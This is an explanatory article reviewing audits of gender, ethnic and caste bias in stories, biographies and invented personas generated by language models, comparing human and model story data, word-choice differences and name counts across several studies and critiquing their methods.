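The human stories came from 1,327 people who answered a survey by *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet. The outlet recruited them through social media and email and offered a chance to win merchandise. To conceal the survey's purpose, it described the task as a repeat of a 1980s study about "predictive tendencies".

Hiding the study's purpose was sensible, because people who knew it was about gender might have written more female characters. The sample is the bigger weakness, because readers who volunteer for such a survey don't represent the public, let alone children's authors. Chance is a smaller problem, since the margin of error on the 13.4% of feminine characters is about two percentage points.

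When only river stories are compared, the share of feminine characters is about five times as high in the human stories as in the models', rather than the six times the paper reports. All the human stories took place at a river, but the models' figure of 2.2% covers four settings. In the models' river stories alone, 2.8% of characters were feminine.

The survey shows that the models wrote fewer female animals than one group of people did. Only a very different sample would erase that gap. But the survey does not show what a fair story collection would look like, because the human writers also wrote three times as many male animals as female ones.

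### How models describe women and men

Mickel and colleagues also compared the words in the generated biographies of women and men within each occupation. In GPT-4o mini's biographies of engineers, the words distinctive of women included "empowered" and "young", and those distinctive of men included "startup" and "technical".

Across occupations, words about care, empathy, mental health, the environment and appearance were mostly distinctive of women. Different sports were distinctive of each gender. Words about family were more often distinctive of men, contrary to the stereotype. These differences matched those in texts where the prompt named a gender, more closely in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5.

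Generating more biographies of women can therefore make a stereotyped description more common. For example, if a model used caring language in 30% of its biographies of women and 15% of its biographies of men, raising the share of biographies about women from 30% to 80% would raise the share of all biographies with caring language from 19.5% to 27%. Nearly nine in ten of the biographies with caring language would then be about women.

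The word differences are well supported, but which of them are harmful is partly a matter of interpretation. The researchers sorted the words into themes after seeing them. They treat words such as "resilience" as harmful because they can make inequality seem like something individuals should overcome alone. A reader could accept the counts and still think that calling an engineer "resilient" is a compliment.

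*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) had fifteen models write children's stories about daughters and sons in five separate runs, to test whether differences in description recurred. In GPT-4.1's stories, language about warmth and connection was 4% to 9% less frequent for sons in every run, after adjusting for the amount of text. The difference in language about acting and achieving was close to zero and changed direction between runs, so an audit based on a single run could have reported a bias towards either gender.

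Models can also write more uniform stories about one group. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender, stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's after every stage of post-training. Stories about women were slightly more varied after fine-tuning, but not significantly so after the later stages. Van der Linden and colleagues, however, found less gender inequality in pay than exists in reality. Their models typically gave men and women in the same job the same salary, while in the median occupation men actually earned about $7,000 more.

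### Who helps and who needs help

Shieh and colleagues asked five models for stories of up to 100 words about school, work and relationships. Half of the 100 prompts described a situation with no power difference, such as a student doing well in a subject. The other half described two characters with unequal power, such as a star student helping a struggling one. The table counts some common first names in the school stories from all five models.

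| Name | Student alone | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Maria was the struggling student in 18% of the 75,000 stories that had one, but the star student in fewer than 1%. The struggling character often had difficulty because they were a foreigner. In one story, Maria has just moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language. Exceptions included Amari, a name mostly used by Black people, which PaLM 2 gave to 1,251 star students.

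The prompts may have contributed to this pattern. In the published examples, "American" describes only the character with power, as in "an American software developer who mentors a new employee". This could imply that the other person is not American. Repeating the experiment with "American" before both characters, or neither, would show how much of the effect remains. The wording can't easily explain why so few Marias and Juans appeared as successful students on their own.

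The largest ratios also need careful interpretation. Claude 2.0 portrayed Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. The direction of the difference is beyond doubt, but two more portrayals as a star student would have cut the ratio from 1,380 to 460, so the counts are more informative than the ratio.

When there was no difference in power, 71% to 84% of characters were white, well above the census share. This appears to contradict van der Linden and colleagues' result, but the two audits used different methods, models and prompts, so comparing them can't establish whether language models changed between 2023 and 2025. Shieh and colleagues inferred race from first names using Florida voter records, so a Sarah counts as about 75% white, whatever the model might have written in an ethnicity field.

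### Other countries and newer models

Most of these audits use American prompts or statistics, but Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, studied caste and religion in GPT-4's outputs about India. Culturally dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population would predict, even when prompts encouraged diversity. Repeating that encouragement helped only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers call this pattern winner-takes-all, and it resembles the modal output for gender in the persona audit.

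There is less evidence on newer models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each and compared the jobs they gave to men and women. The gap was smallest for GPT-5 nano and the much older GPT-4, which both scored 54, and largest for Mistral Medium, which scored 90. The score covers only the ten jobs each model gave most often to each gender, so the models were compared on different lists of jobs.

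GPT-5.1, from 2025, is the newest commercial model with published gender shares in these audits. It made 65% of animals male, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, so results for one model are an unreliable guide to its successor. Shieh and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers had tested their own models for bias only in limited contexts, and none of the audits described here could use a developer's count of who appears in its model's stories.
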